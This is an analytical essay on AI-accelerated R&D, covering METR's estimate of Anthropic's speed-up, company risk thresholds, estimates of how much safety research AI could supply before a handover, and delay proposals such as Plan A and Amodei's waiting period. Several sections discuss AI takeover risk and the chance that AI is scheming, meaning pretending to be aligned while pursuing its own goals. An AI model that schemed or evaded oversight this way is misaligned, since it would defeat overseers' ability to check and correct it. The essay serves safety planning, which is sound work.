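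In August, Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of its risk report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2x, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the same document to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

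The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it suggested a margin that didn't exist. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

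In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra believes it already has, and the three conditions support this view fairly well. The measured speed-up is about 2x. METR attributes around 80% of it to AI, and the policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial share, so even Tadepalli's lower estimate might be enough. Further acceleration is likely because there are no obvious bottlenecks.

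The weak point of the 1.9x figure is that its baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's rule. METR compared recent progress with the average for March 2024 to October 2025, while the rule requires double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within that period, the speed-up under the rule is lower than 1.9x. If AI was already helping significantly by 2025, the right baseline is earlier and probably slower, which would make the speed-up higher.

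### What forecasters expected

A speed-up of this size in 2026 would have surprised many forecasters a year earlier. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey asking AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at general forecasting) how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was about 20%, and the superforecasters' was lower.

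METR's range for Anthropic in October 2026 already extends to 3x, with more than two years to go. This is consistent with the forecasters' one-in-five chance, and the figure for all developers is still only 1.4x. But the survey is out of date as a guide to what informed people expect. It is now mainly useful as evidence that experts took the possibility seriously before anyone had measured a speed-up.

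### Could a company tell that it had crossed its threshold?

Even Anthropic, the company best placed to judge, can't say with confidence whether the speed-up is above 2x. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x as a probability distribution, the chance that the true speed-up is above 2x is roughly 40%. The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method, which changes the estimate even more. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

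OpenAI's lower threshold depends on how much a hypothetical assistant would be worth. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but this doesn't show what the assistant would be worth, because it measures running time. A 5x speed-up should be much easier to recognise than a 2x one, but OpenAI would recognise it late because the higher threshold requires it to last "several months". If that means three months, the company would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold applied, or two and a half years of progress if it means six.

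The LessWrong post on OpenAI's threshold suggests that OpenAI should halt when an independent body finds that the time horizon has reached two months, a rule that outsiders could check. The horizon is now 27 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two months of full-time work in about December 2027. This rule would avoid arguments about baselines and causes. But it would stop a company based on a measure that leaves out judgement and gives little information about actual speed, and that METR finds increasingly hard to extend.

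OpenAI has since proposed a different shared measure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan for limits that would apply to all developers. One way to tell when a model reaches them would be perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text. Developers could measure it often, using little computing power, but like Anthropic's similar measure, it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not proposed a specific limit.

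Better measurement would not solve everything, because each company also decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must have an outside reviewer examine a heavily redacted risk report. The review is therefore guaranteed only after Anthropic has decided the question that most needs an independent answer. In practice, Anthropic gave METR access before reaching that conclusion, and the trust that oversees the company can request a review at any time. But outsiders largely cannot check METR's estimate because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to avoid helping other developers.

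A company could deal with the uncertainty by treating a threshold as crossed once it can no longer rule out having crossed it. By that standard, Anthropic should have treated its own threshold as crossed by August at the latest, when it privately thought a doubling plausible. A false alarm would have been a small burden, since the main consequences are better security, more monitoring and outside review. The same standard would be much more burdensome for OpenAI, whose Critical threshold requires a halt, and would give the company a strong reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour.

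## Estimates of how many years of safety research AI would supply

The thresholds in company rules depend on how fast AI research is going. Safety plans also depend on how much safety research AI could do before it becomes too capable for people to control. The few people who have tried to estimate this did so in blog posts and forum comments, and they admit that some of their inputs are made up. Their arithmetic is still useful because it shows which guesses matter.

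### 1.5 million researchers for 15 months

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered a scenario in which a cautious coalition of AI developers is a few months ahead of its competitors. The coalition advances as fast as they do until going further would create a serious risk of AI taking over, then stops capabilities research and puts all its effort into alignment until they catch up.

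How much work this yields depends on how many AI researchers the coalition can run. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, the companion post behind Finnveden's inputs, argues that anyone who can afford to train a very large model can also afford to run a great many copies of it. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on one, so the chips that trained a model in a year can generate about three times its training data in the next year. Finnveden uses these inputs:

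- The coalition trains its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023.
- The same chips can then generate about 23 million tokens a second.
- Each stream of text runs at 50 tokens a second.
- It takes 100 tokens to match one second of a human researcher's work, and ten streams can share them.

An AI researcher running ten streams at once does five seconds of human work every second. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of human work in a month. Finnveden calculates that the chips could run 15,000 such researchers. The better-known figure of 1.5 million assumes a training run that uses 1,000 times as much compute and takes four months instead of twelve. Both figures assume a one-month lead, and a three-month lead would give each researcher 45 months of work.

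Finnveden's inputs imply 46,000 researchers, three times the estimate of 15,000, because 23 million tokens a second is enough for 46,000 researchers using 500 tokens a second each. The estimate is too low because the calculation includes the 24-hour day in the researchers' speed but not in the total amount of work.

A factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty about the 100 tokens, a number Finnveden "more-or-less made up". If matching a second of human work took 1,000 tokens, the coalition would get a tenth as much research. It also matters whether ten streams can share the work. If the 100 tokens had to come one after another, as they do when current models reason at length before answering, each researcher would do only 1.5 months of work in a month. The chips could run ten times as many researchers, but that wouldn't help with research that has to happen in sequence.

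The training runs in the example are also very large. The smaller one takes about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, at least 150 times as many as most of the Claude models released in 2026. A model trained with $10^{26}$ operations in four months would give only about 3,700 researchers by Finnveden's count, if the coalition ran it only on the chips that trained it. A company with many more chips than it uses for one training run could have far more researchers.

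Even if a headcount is correct, years of progress do not grow in proportion to it. Suppose alignment had 500 human researchers. Under the harshest penalty for parallel work mentioned earlier, having 15,000 instead would make progress about 4 times as fast, and if they also worked 15 times as fast, the total speedup would be 58. A month of lead would then supply about five years of progress, or about 31 years with 1.5 million researchers. A hundredfold difference in headcount thus produces only a sixfold difference in progress. Both results assume that the researchers never have to wait for experiments or for people to check their work.

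Finnveden was particularly worried that if alignment methods rely on human supervisors, there may be too few of them and they may be too slow, so most of the extra labour would be wasted. Theft is another danger, because a competitor who steals the model ends the lead at once.

### The plan of 2024: two to three times the productivity

Others in AI safety were counting on much less help. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay in several parts, describes the plan as its author understood it in mid-2024:

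1. Buy time, mainly through conditional promises by AI companies to pause when their models become too dangerous.
2. Build AI that can make researchers two to three times as productive, and find ways to align or control it. These methods don't have to work on anything smarter.
3. Use the AI's work to find technical and political solutions.

The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to "wing it". A commenter says this is the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field.

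If alignment research depends on compute as much as algorithmic progress does in Redwood Research's formula, doubling or tripling productivity would make alignment progress only 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. A one-year lead would then supply less than two years of research, so a plan with such a small multiplier depends mostly on the first step.

That step has gone badly. The second part of *Have we already lost?* says that voluntary commitments seem unlikely to hold, since even Anthropic has loosened the ones it pioneered, and that AI may do almost all coding by 2028. If Anthropic's staff are anywhere near right that AI helps them get four times as much done, the field may have the multiplier it planned for but less calendar time to use it. *Have we already lost?* still answers no, partly because makeshift alignment of current models is going better than expected.

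### 9.5 years of progress in five

Ryan Greenblatt gave a more detailed estimate around 21 September 2025, in a comment under Raemon's LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* (2025). The post defends the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt had objected that people would have a huge amount of AI labour to use on alignment before anyone built superintelligence. Another commenter, habryka, doubted that they could get so much without a long pause, and Greenblatt tried to estimate the amount.

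Greenblatt assumes that an AI company spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of AI takeover, not counting safety work it would do anyway for commercial reasons, and never slows down for long. The first step ends in late 2030 with AI fit for handover, meaning capable enough to take over all safety work.

| Period | What AI can do at the start | Average speed-up of safety research | Years of progress |
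|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to late 2028 | Too little to matter | 1x | 3 |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 | Triple the labour in AI research | 2.5x | 2.5 |
| Late 2029 to late 2030 | Superhuman coding | 4x | 4 |

This adds up to 9.5 years of progress in five years, or 1.9 times the unaided pace. More than two thirds of that progress comes in the last two years. Those are also the only years when researchers can study AI close to the kind they will hand over to, so an hour of research is probably more useful then.

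Greenblatt calls the speed-ups slightly conservative. They are modest compared with those in AI 2027, where algorithms improve about 11 times faster on average between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. If safety research sped up that much in the last year, the total would be 16.5 years. Greenblatt expects AI to help mainly with engineering and running experiments at first, and with the rest of the work later.

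Safety researchers' guesses about the speedup depend heavily on the project. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher who studies how neural networks work internally guessed that 6 to 12 months of tool improvements, without better models, would make the team's work 3x to 5x faster than a year earlier. AI agents could run batches of small experiments, look at the results and start the next batch. Slightly better models might bring the figure to 10x.

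Two months later the researcher cut the guess to 1.5x to 2x. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret. Greenblatt's 2.5x and 4x are averages for better AI, so the lower guess doesn't refute them. But if safety research went only 1.5 times as fast in the fourth year and twice as fast in the fifth, the five years would supply 6.5 years of progress instead of 9.5.

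The dates have aged worse than the speed-ups. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped to write, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments don't intervene, so AI would be fit for handover before late 2030. The AI Futures Project's November estimate for Anthropic implies that AI has already more than tripled research labour there, two years ahead of the table. (Greenblatt's own estimate in August was only 1.7x.)

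If the tripling did happen in autumn 2026, the three unaided years would become one. The total would fall to 7.5 years of progress if the next two stages still took a year each, and to 4.25 if they took six months each. AI would be just as useful in both cases as in Greenblatt's table, but in the six-month case safety researchers would get less than half as much done before the handover, because they would have two years instead of five.

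### Twenty years of work in three weeks

After the handover, the AI has to align its successors with 5% of the company's resources, while the other 95% goes to making them more capable. Greenblatt guesses that the AI will find a way to align systems of any ability if it gets 20 serial years of work from more than 100,000 AI researchers before AI becomes three standard deviations more capable. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities vary.) If it gets less, he guesses that AI takes over. He calls this "one really stupid guess" and says it is somewhat more pessimistic than his actual view.

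These 20 years can't be meaningfully added to the 9.5, because the 20 years are working time for a workforce much larger than today's, while the 9.5 years are progress at the pace of today's field.

Greenblatt assumes that the AI works at 40 times human speed, so it would do 20 years of work in half a year. Half a year is probably too long, since he thinks AI has about a 65% chance of gaining the three standard deviations within that time. But the AI doing the research also improves along the way, and he supposes that an improvement of one standard deviation is equivalent to a threefold increase in speed, and two standard deviations to a tenfold increase.

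Continuing the pattern gives about 30-fold for the third. If gaining all three takes $T$ years and the effective speed grows smoothly from 40x, the work done is

$$40\,T \times \frac{30-1}{\ln 30} \approx 341\,T$$

years. Twenty years of work then require a $T$ of about 0.06, or three weeks, close to Greenblatt's own answer of 0.05. If the speed instead jumps at each standard deviation, the average is 187x and the work takes about 0.1 years, or between five and six weeks. Greenblatt concludes that alignment keeps up with perhaps 80% probability.

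With smooth growth, about 70% of the work comes from AI that is more than two standard deviations beyond the handover level. That AI must be aligned before it can be trusted to do the work, and the general solution doesn't exist yet, so temporary methods would have to keep working through most of the growth in capability. If they failed after two standard deviations, only the work done before then would count, and getting 20 years of it would require $T$ to be about ten weeks instead of three.

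The 5% share affects the amount of safety research less than the available time does, because it determines how many AI researchers work on safety but not how fast each of them works. Cutting the share to 1% would leave 20,000 researchers instead of Greenblatt's 100,000, and under the harshest penalty for parallel work they would get about half as much done. Cutting the available time to a fifth would eliminate four fifths of the work. On these assumptions, a company that wants more safety research gains more from slowing down than from raising the share by the same factor.

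### Why not 100 years?

Earlier in the discussion, Greenblatt had given the example of a million AIs, somewhat smarter than people, each working on alignment for 100 years. Habryka pointed out that the new requirement was for a tenth as many AIs working a fifth as long, which is 50 times less work. Greenblatt replied that a factor of 50 was within his margin of error. He had meant the larger figure only as a case in which people's understanding would clearly have moved beyond current techniques, and the smaller one was closer to his best guess of what would remove most of the risk. Habryka found the smaller amount much less implausible but still disagreed.

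If speed grows smoothly, 100 serial years take about 0.29 years, or three and a half months, and the company also needs ten times as many AI researchers. Greenblatt's figures imply roughly a 20% chance that AI gains three standard deviations within 0.05 years, and give a 65% chance that it does so within half a year. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about a 55% chance within 0.29 years. So even if the extra researchers are available, a change within the margin of error lowers the chance of success from 80% to less than 50%.

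Eli Lifland raised a different problem, that Greenblatt varies the speed of capabilities research but keeps the amount of alignment work needed fixed. If small experiments teach researchers little, for example, both kinds of research will be slow. Suppose AI is equally likely to take 2 or 20 weeks to become dangerous, and alignment is equally likely to take 1 or 10 weeks. If the two are independent, alignment finishes too late one time in four, when it takes 10 weeks and AI takes 2. If they are always slow together or fast together, alignment always finishes in time.

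This correlation helps only if alignment typically takes less time than capabilities. If it typically takes more, the correlation makes it less likely that alignment will finish first by luck. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but noted that if intelligence has a simple core that researchers can discover from first principles, AI could advance very quickly while alignment stays hard.

More fundamentally, Soares doubts that any amount of weak AI labour would produce a solution. If that is right, it does not matter whether the problem requires 20 years of research or 100.

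### From years of research to risk

The speed-ups of 2.5x and 4x assume that the AI isn't scheming, that is, pretending to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman coder has a 20% chance of scheming without countermeasures, and AI fit for handover has a 40% chance. He treats scheming by the coder as survivable, but it could still ruin much of the research the coder helps with. Without the four years of progress expected from the final year, the total is only 5.5 years.

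Scheming at the handover is fatal in this calculation because nobody checks the AI's work closely afterwards. Greenblatt guesses that safety research could reduce the 40% to about 15% if the company spends its 5% well, or to 25% if it spends the money as he expects companies to. The handover can also fail if the AI judges poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check, or if the company never seriously tries to prepare for it.

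| Risk | Likely use of the 5% | Good use of the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is scheming at the handover | 25% | 15% |
| The handover fails for other reasons | 60% | 20% |
| Greenblatt's total up to the handover | About 70% | About 25% |
| Total implied by the first two rows | 70% | 32% |
| Total including a 20% risk afterwards | 76% | 46% |

Greenblatt's total for a well-used budget is a little lower than his figures imply. It also excludes the risk after the handover, which he estimates separately. The combined risk of failure is 46% at best, so even in the better column success is only slightly more likely than failure.

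Both columns have the same 9.5 years of research, but the risk up to the handover differs by a factor of two or more, depending on what the researchers work on and whether the company acts on the results. An estimate of how many years AI will supply therefore leaves out at least half of the information a safety plan needs.

Greenblatt soon added that 60% was too pessimistic but didn't give a new figure. With 40% instead, the total for the likely use of the budget would be 55% up to the handover and 64% overall. He also expects reality to be somewhat better than the calculation, because companies might slow down or try something other than a handover.

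### A month of lead, or a 500-fold speed-up

By February 2026 Greenblatt was more optimistic about what happens after the handover. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he puts the chance that AI manages the remaining risks at perhaps over 90%, with only about a month of lead. This estimate assumes that the handover goes well and treats scheming as a separate problem, so it is comparable to the 80% in the 2025 comment, not to the totals above.

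Greenblatt expects AI at the handover level to work more than 30 times as fast as people. At exactly 30x, a month supplies two and a half years of serial work, far less than the 20 years he required before. Supplying 20 years in a month would take an average speed of 240x. The smooth growth in the earlier calculation would supply enough, 28 years of work in a month, but the AI would have to become much more capable during that month, and that increase in capability is what makes alignment urgent.

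The AI could also use its first weeks to gain more time, for instance by helping governments agree to slow down. And it would no longer be limited to 5% of the company's resources. The right share for safety is as uncertain as the number of years. Greenblatt acknowledges that keeping AI trustworthy could take ten times as much effort as making it more capable, in which case a company would have to spend about 91% of its research effort on safety.

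He also sees little benefit in waiting for a faster AI before handing over. Amdahl's law applies here too, because people would probably need at least a few months to prepare the handover, whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

*Diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning*, a LessWrong post that builds on Greenblatt's argument, starts from the deadline instead. A responsible company has three months before a competitor sets off a software intelligence explosion, and it needs 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress to prepare. That takes a speed-up of 100x to 500x. The post's author thinks AI could manage 500x, for these reasons:

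| Advantage of AI | Factor |
|---|---|
| Thinks faster | 50 |
| 100,000 researchers instead of 1,000 | 10 to 20 |
| Works around the clock | 3 |

These factors multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000, so 500x leaves room for some of them to be wrong. Even with the harshest penalty for parallel work, where the extra researchers would contribute a factor of only 6.3, the product would be about 950.

A shortage of compute would slow progress more. If safety research depended on experiments as much as Redwood Research's formula assumes algorithmic research does, a labour speed-up of 1,500x to 3,000x would make progress only about 56 to 82 times as fast. Three months would then supply 14 to 20 years of progress, which is below the low end of what the company needs. However, the author has mostly conceptual work in mind, such as questions about the nature of agency, for which thinking may matter much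 more than experiments.

The 500x speed-up also requires people to stop checking the work as it is done. If people keep checking it, the author guesses that AI assistance might give a 10x speed-up, or two and a half years of progress in three months. A company that needs at least 25 years of progress would have to take longer than three months or trust AI whose work nobody has checked.

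## Plans that ask for more calendar time

A company that needs 25 years of safety research would need a 100x speed-up to finish it in three months, but only 10x to finish it in two and a half years. Some plans therefore try to get more calendar time, though this demands more of companies and governments.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they require. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and gives developers about ten years to invest heavily in safety while AI improves in a slow, controlled way. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety and aims for a fast, possibly "janky" handover to AI. In Plan D, a small team inside the company works on safety with little company support, limited compute, and almost no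 lead time.

| Plan | Lead time | Safety research at 4x | Speed-up needed for ten years of research | Labour speed-up that takes | Share of the work that can keep its old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | 40 years | None | None | All of it |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 4 to 12 years | 3.3x to 10x | 9x to 66x | 10% to 30% |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 8 months to 3 years | 13x to 60x | 110x to 1,700x | 1.7% to 7.5% |
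| D | Almost none | Almost none | No realistic figure | No realistic figure | Almost none |

The 4x is Greenblatt's guess at how much AI will speed up safety research in the last year before a handover. The labour column uses Redwood Research's formula with compute held fixed, so it assumes that safety research needs compute as much as work on algorithms does. The last column applies Amdahl's law and assumes that AI does everything else instantly.

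Halving the lead time doubles the speed-up a plan needs, but it multiplies the labour needed by about 3.5. Doubling the lead time therefore helps a developer as much as making its researchers about 3.5 times as fast.

The last column is probably the harder constraint for Plan C. Suppose 5% of safety research is checking that people have to do, and that this part never gets faster. A decade of research then includes six months of checking. A company with a nine-month lead would have three months left for the other 9.5 years of work, so it would have to do that work 38 times faster. A company with a two-month lead would not have enough time to finish the checking.

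Plan D is less hopeless than it looks in the table, because safety research also happens before any lead time starts. Greenblatt's estimate of 9.5 years of progress by late 2030 assumed a company that never slows down for long. At 4x, nine months of lead would add three years of progress, and Plan A's ten years would add 40. The 4x may well be too low for Plan A, since AI would keep improving during that time.

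### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario with the same name and about the same length of delay as Greenblatt's Plan A. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland are among its six authors. It is a recommendation, while the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

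From the middle of 2026, 2030 is about four years away and 2040 about 14. To do as much safety research by 2030 as people could do by 2040 without AI's help, researchers would need an average speed-up of about 3.5x, starting immediately. That is close to Greenblatt's 4x, but Greenblatt expected AI to help that much only in the last year.

In the plan Kokotajlo describes in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each checks that the other complies. The agreement depends on knowing where the chips are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a joint regulatory regime under which at least 98.5% of China's AI chips would be at sites open to audits. By Redwood Research's formula, a secret project with the remaining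 1.5% would improve its algorithms about 67 times more slowly than if it had all of China's chips, assuming it needed chips both to run its AI researchers and to carry out their experiments.

In the scenario, algorithmic progress is deliberately slowed while compute keeps growing, so that most improvement in AI comes from more compute. This weakens the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, because AI can find and use a better algorithm within a day, but adding compute requires building data centres, which takes longer.

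As a rough illustration, suppose algorithms stopped improving and compute grew at its usual rate. If algorithms account for half to two thirds of AI progress, a decade would then bring 3.3 to 5 years' worth of progress. Alignment researchers working at their unaided pace would do ten years of research in that time, two to three times as much for each step in AI's abilities as they do now. Algorithms only slow down in the scenario, which would reduce this advantage, though AI's help with alignment would add to it.

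Alignment researchers would also have much better access. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public and dozens of companies worldwide to catch up with the leaders, whereas in AI 2027 about ten people worked on aligning the most advanced system. Publishing everything also means that a competitor gains little by stealing algorithms. The countries would deter each other from cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning each could wreck the other's data centres.

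During the ten years of delay, the economy would still roughly double every year, far faster than the 10% to 20% annual growth Amodei has considered. Only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. AI that can replace so many workers could presumably do much of the alignment research too, so safety researchers might have a speed-up well above 4x for a good part of the decade.

### Objections to Plan A

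A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement thinks publishing all AI research is a mistake. Somebody might find and publish an algorithm so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make auditing large data centres useless. The critic wants governments to restrict what researchers may publish, as the United States does for sensitive radar technology. Defenders replied that the scenario already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress, and one added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and check companies' arguments that their AI is safe.

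Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not keep such an algorithm from the American and Chinese governments, because each would have people in the other's laboratories. Either could then run it in secret. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, but valued any delay.

If superintelligence needs a lot of compute, publication does little harm and makes the agreement easier to enforce. If it doesn't, a new algorithm could make the agreement fail suddenly, and the growth in compute would make things worse because there would be many more chips to run the algorithm on. I found no good answer to this second case from the scenario's defenders in the discussion, beyond slowing the search for such algorithms.

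A variant that one commenter calls "Plan A*" avoids the build-up of chips. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve at whatever pace that allows, which the commenter thinks would often give 15 to 30 years. Redwood Research's formula suggests the restrictions would have to be severe. Cutting compute for experiments to a tenth would still leave algorithmic progress at about a third of its pace if the amount of research labour stayed the same. Progress would slow further if there were also fewer chips to run AI researchers on.

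Others think that ten years is too short. The scenario includes an alternative, Plan S, that tries to gain more than 25 years, and one of the scenario's authors granted that it "might even be better than Plan A". A commenter wanted to use the extra time to make people more intelligent, because they thought humanity may be nowhere near understanding alignment. The author replied that raising the intelligence of most of the world's population was almost impossible in less than 30 years, and unlikely even in 60. If alignment has to wait for a more intelligent generation, Plan A is too short at any speed-up, because the children would take just as long to grow up even if AI sped up the biology research.

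Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, object to the delay itself. Semafor reports their criticism and quotes Kokotajlo's reply: "We're not exactly de-growthers." The yearly doubling of the economy supports him. But readers of Astral Codex Ten asked what happens if AI progresses more slowly than the scenario assumes. The economy then wouldn't boom like that, and holding back algorithms would delay useful inventions for nothing. The ban on intelligence explosions would do less harm in that case, since there would be no explosion to prevent.

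The day after publication, Larsen listed open questions about whether the plan is feasible and desirable in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), and called for equally detailed scenarios of competing plans. Larsen and Greenblatt have also drafted a roadmap for a responsible company that has only the few months Plan C allows. They label it a very rough draft, according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

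### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026) proposes much shorter delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law for the most advanced AI developers that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. According to the details quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a company that has trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

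Amodei wants a workable line between harmless and dangerous uses of AI in AI research. At the harmless end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model might build its successor, which builds the next one, without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. The wait is meant to act as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods keep a nuclear reaction from running away while the reactor still produces power, so the aim is to slow the loop, not to gain a particular number of years for safety research.

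Amodei is more explicit about safety research in his September essay, where he writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He explains that he didn't think so in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. By this argument, a year of delay helps more when it comes late, which matches Greenblatt's view that research on AI close to the handover level is the most useful.

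Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) notes that safety and security staff may use the new model during those two weeks. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

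The table shows how much safety research would fit into these periods and into the total delays that one simulation predicts. Amodei did not calculate any of these products.

| Calendar time | At 4x | At 10x |
|---|---|---|
| One 14-day wait | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |
| One wait of 60 to 90 days | 8 to 12 months | 20 to 30 months |
| 37 days, the simulated total delay from 14-day waits | 5 months | 1 year |
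| 126 days, the simulated total delay from 60-day waits | 17 months | 3.5 years |
| The extra year or two in Amodei's September essay | 4 to 8 years | 10 to 20 years |

### How much delay a wait causes

A 60-day wait delays AI progress by less than 60 days, because the company goes on using its previous model. If that model makes capabilities research four times as fast and the new one would make it six times as fast, the company makes 240 days' worth of progress during the wait instead of 360. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 120 days in 20, so the wait delays it by 20 days.

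The wait also benefits safety researchers, because for two months the company uses its best AI only for safety work. If the new model makes their work six times as fast too, they get 360 days of research done while their colleagues in capabilities get 240. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the company may at first do nothing with a new model except test its safety. This gives more protection against a dangerous model, but safety researchers lose their advantage because they also have to use the old model during the wait.

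The delays add up over successive AI models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how fast AI would improve. In that model, 60-day waits delay superintelligence by about four months, and 14-day waits by about one month. They conclude that the proposal in its present form would not gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts four times since April 2025, so the exact number of days is unreliable, but the conclusion would hold even if the delay were twice as long, or about eight months.

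Häggström, who wants companies to stop developing such AI altogether, reaches a similar result with a simpler calculation. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, and no progress happens during the waits, the 14-day waits add up to 84 days. The assumption of no progress favors Amodei, since progress does continue during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of Häggström's.

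A longer wait could give the year or two of delay. Between the 14-day and 60-day results, each additional day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that held for longer waits, waiting about six months would delay superintelligence by a year, and waiting about a year would delay it by two. In an earlier post that annawang quotes, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies should use only AI trained at least nine months ago for AI research. By the same crude extrapolation, that would delay superintelligence by about a year and a half, enough time for six years of safety research at a 4x speedup.

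Another part of Amodei's proposed law might delay AI by more than the waiting period. It would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. The length of the delay would depend on how much safety research sped up. If a threshold required ten more years of safety research at the current pace, a company would wait two and a half years with a 4x speedup, one year with a 10x speedup, and the full ten years with no speedup.

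### Delay and competitors

Amodei will not adopt the longer waits until OpenAI and other competitors have to do the same. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei answers that AI can be built safely and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first.

Whichever of them is right, the time available depends on the size of the leads. According to Parekh, Amodei says that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of each other, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that slows down alone can therefore gain perhaps three months before another takes its place, which is in the lower half of the range for Greenblatt's Plan C. At 4x, three months would give a year of safety research. An American law that binds all the leading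 companies could gain six to twelve months before China catches up, or two to four years of research at the same rate.

The upper end of Amodei's "year or two" and most of Plan B's range are both longer than that. To get that much time, the United States would have to widen its lead, for instance through the chip export controls that Amodei supports, or persuade China to slow down too.

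## Whether alignment research would speed up as much as capabilities research

Extra calendar time is more useful if AI speeds up alignment research, but most published multipliers, including METR's estimate for Anthropic, describe how fast AI capabilities improve. If capabilities research becomes ten times as fast and alignment research only three times as fast, each advance in capabilities will come with 30% as much alignment research as it does now.

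Many people are counting on alignment research to keep up with capabilities research. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the hope is that AI will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion.

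### Research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds by how people judge the results.

Researchers judge "number-go-up" work by whether a score improved. A lot of capabilities research is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as making a model less prone to tell users what they want to hear. In "normal science", researchers ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematics correct their mistakes. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this category. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. This includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, and in alignment it includes theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and the overall case that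 a system is safe.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it rather than by how deep it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he counts it as normal science because it made predictions that physicists could test.

Work that people can't check is hard to automate because developers improve AI by telling good output from bad. Without a reliable way to do that, they may train AI to produce research that appeals to reviewers' biases. People have a poor record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries, and alignment researchers disagree about which work in their field is good.

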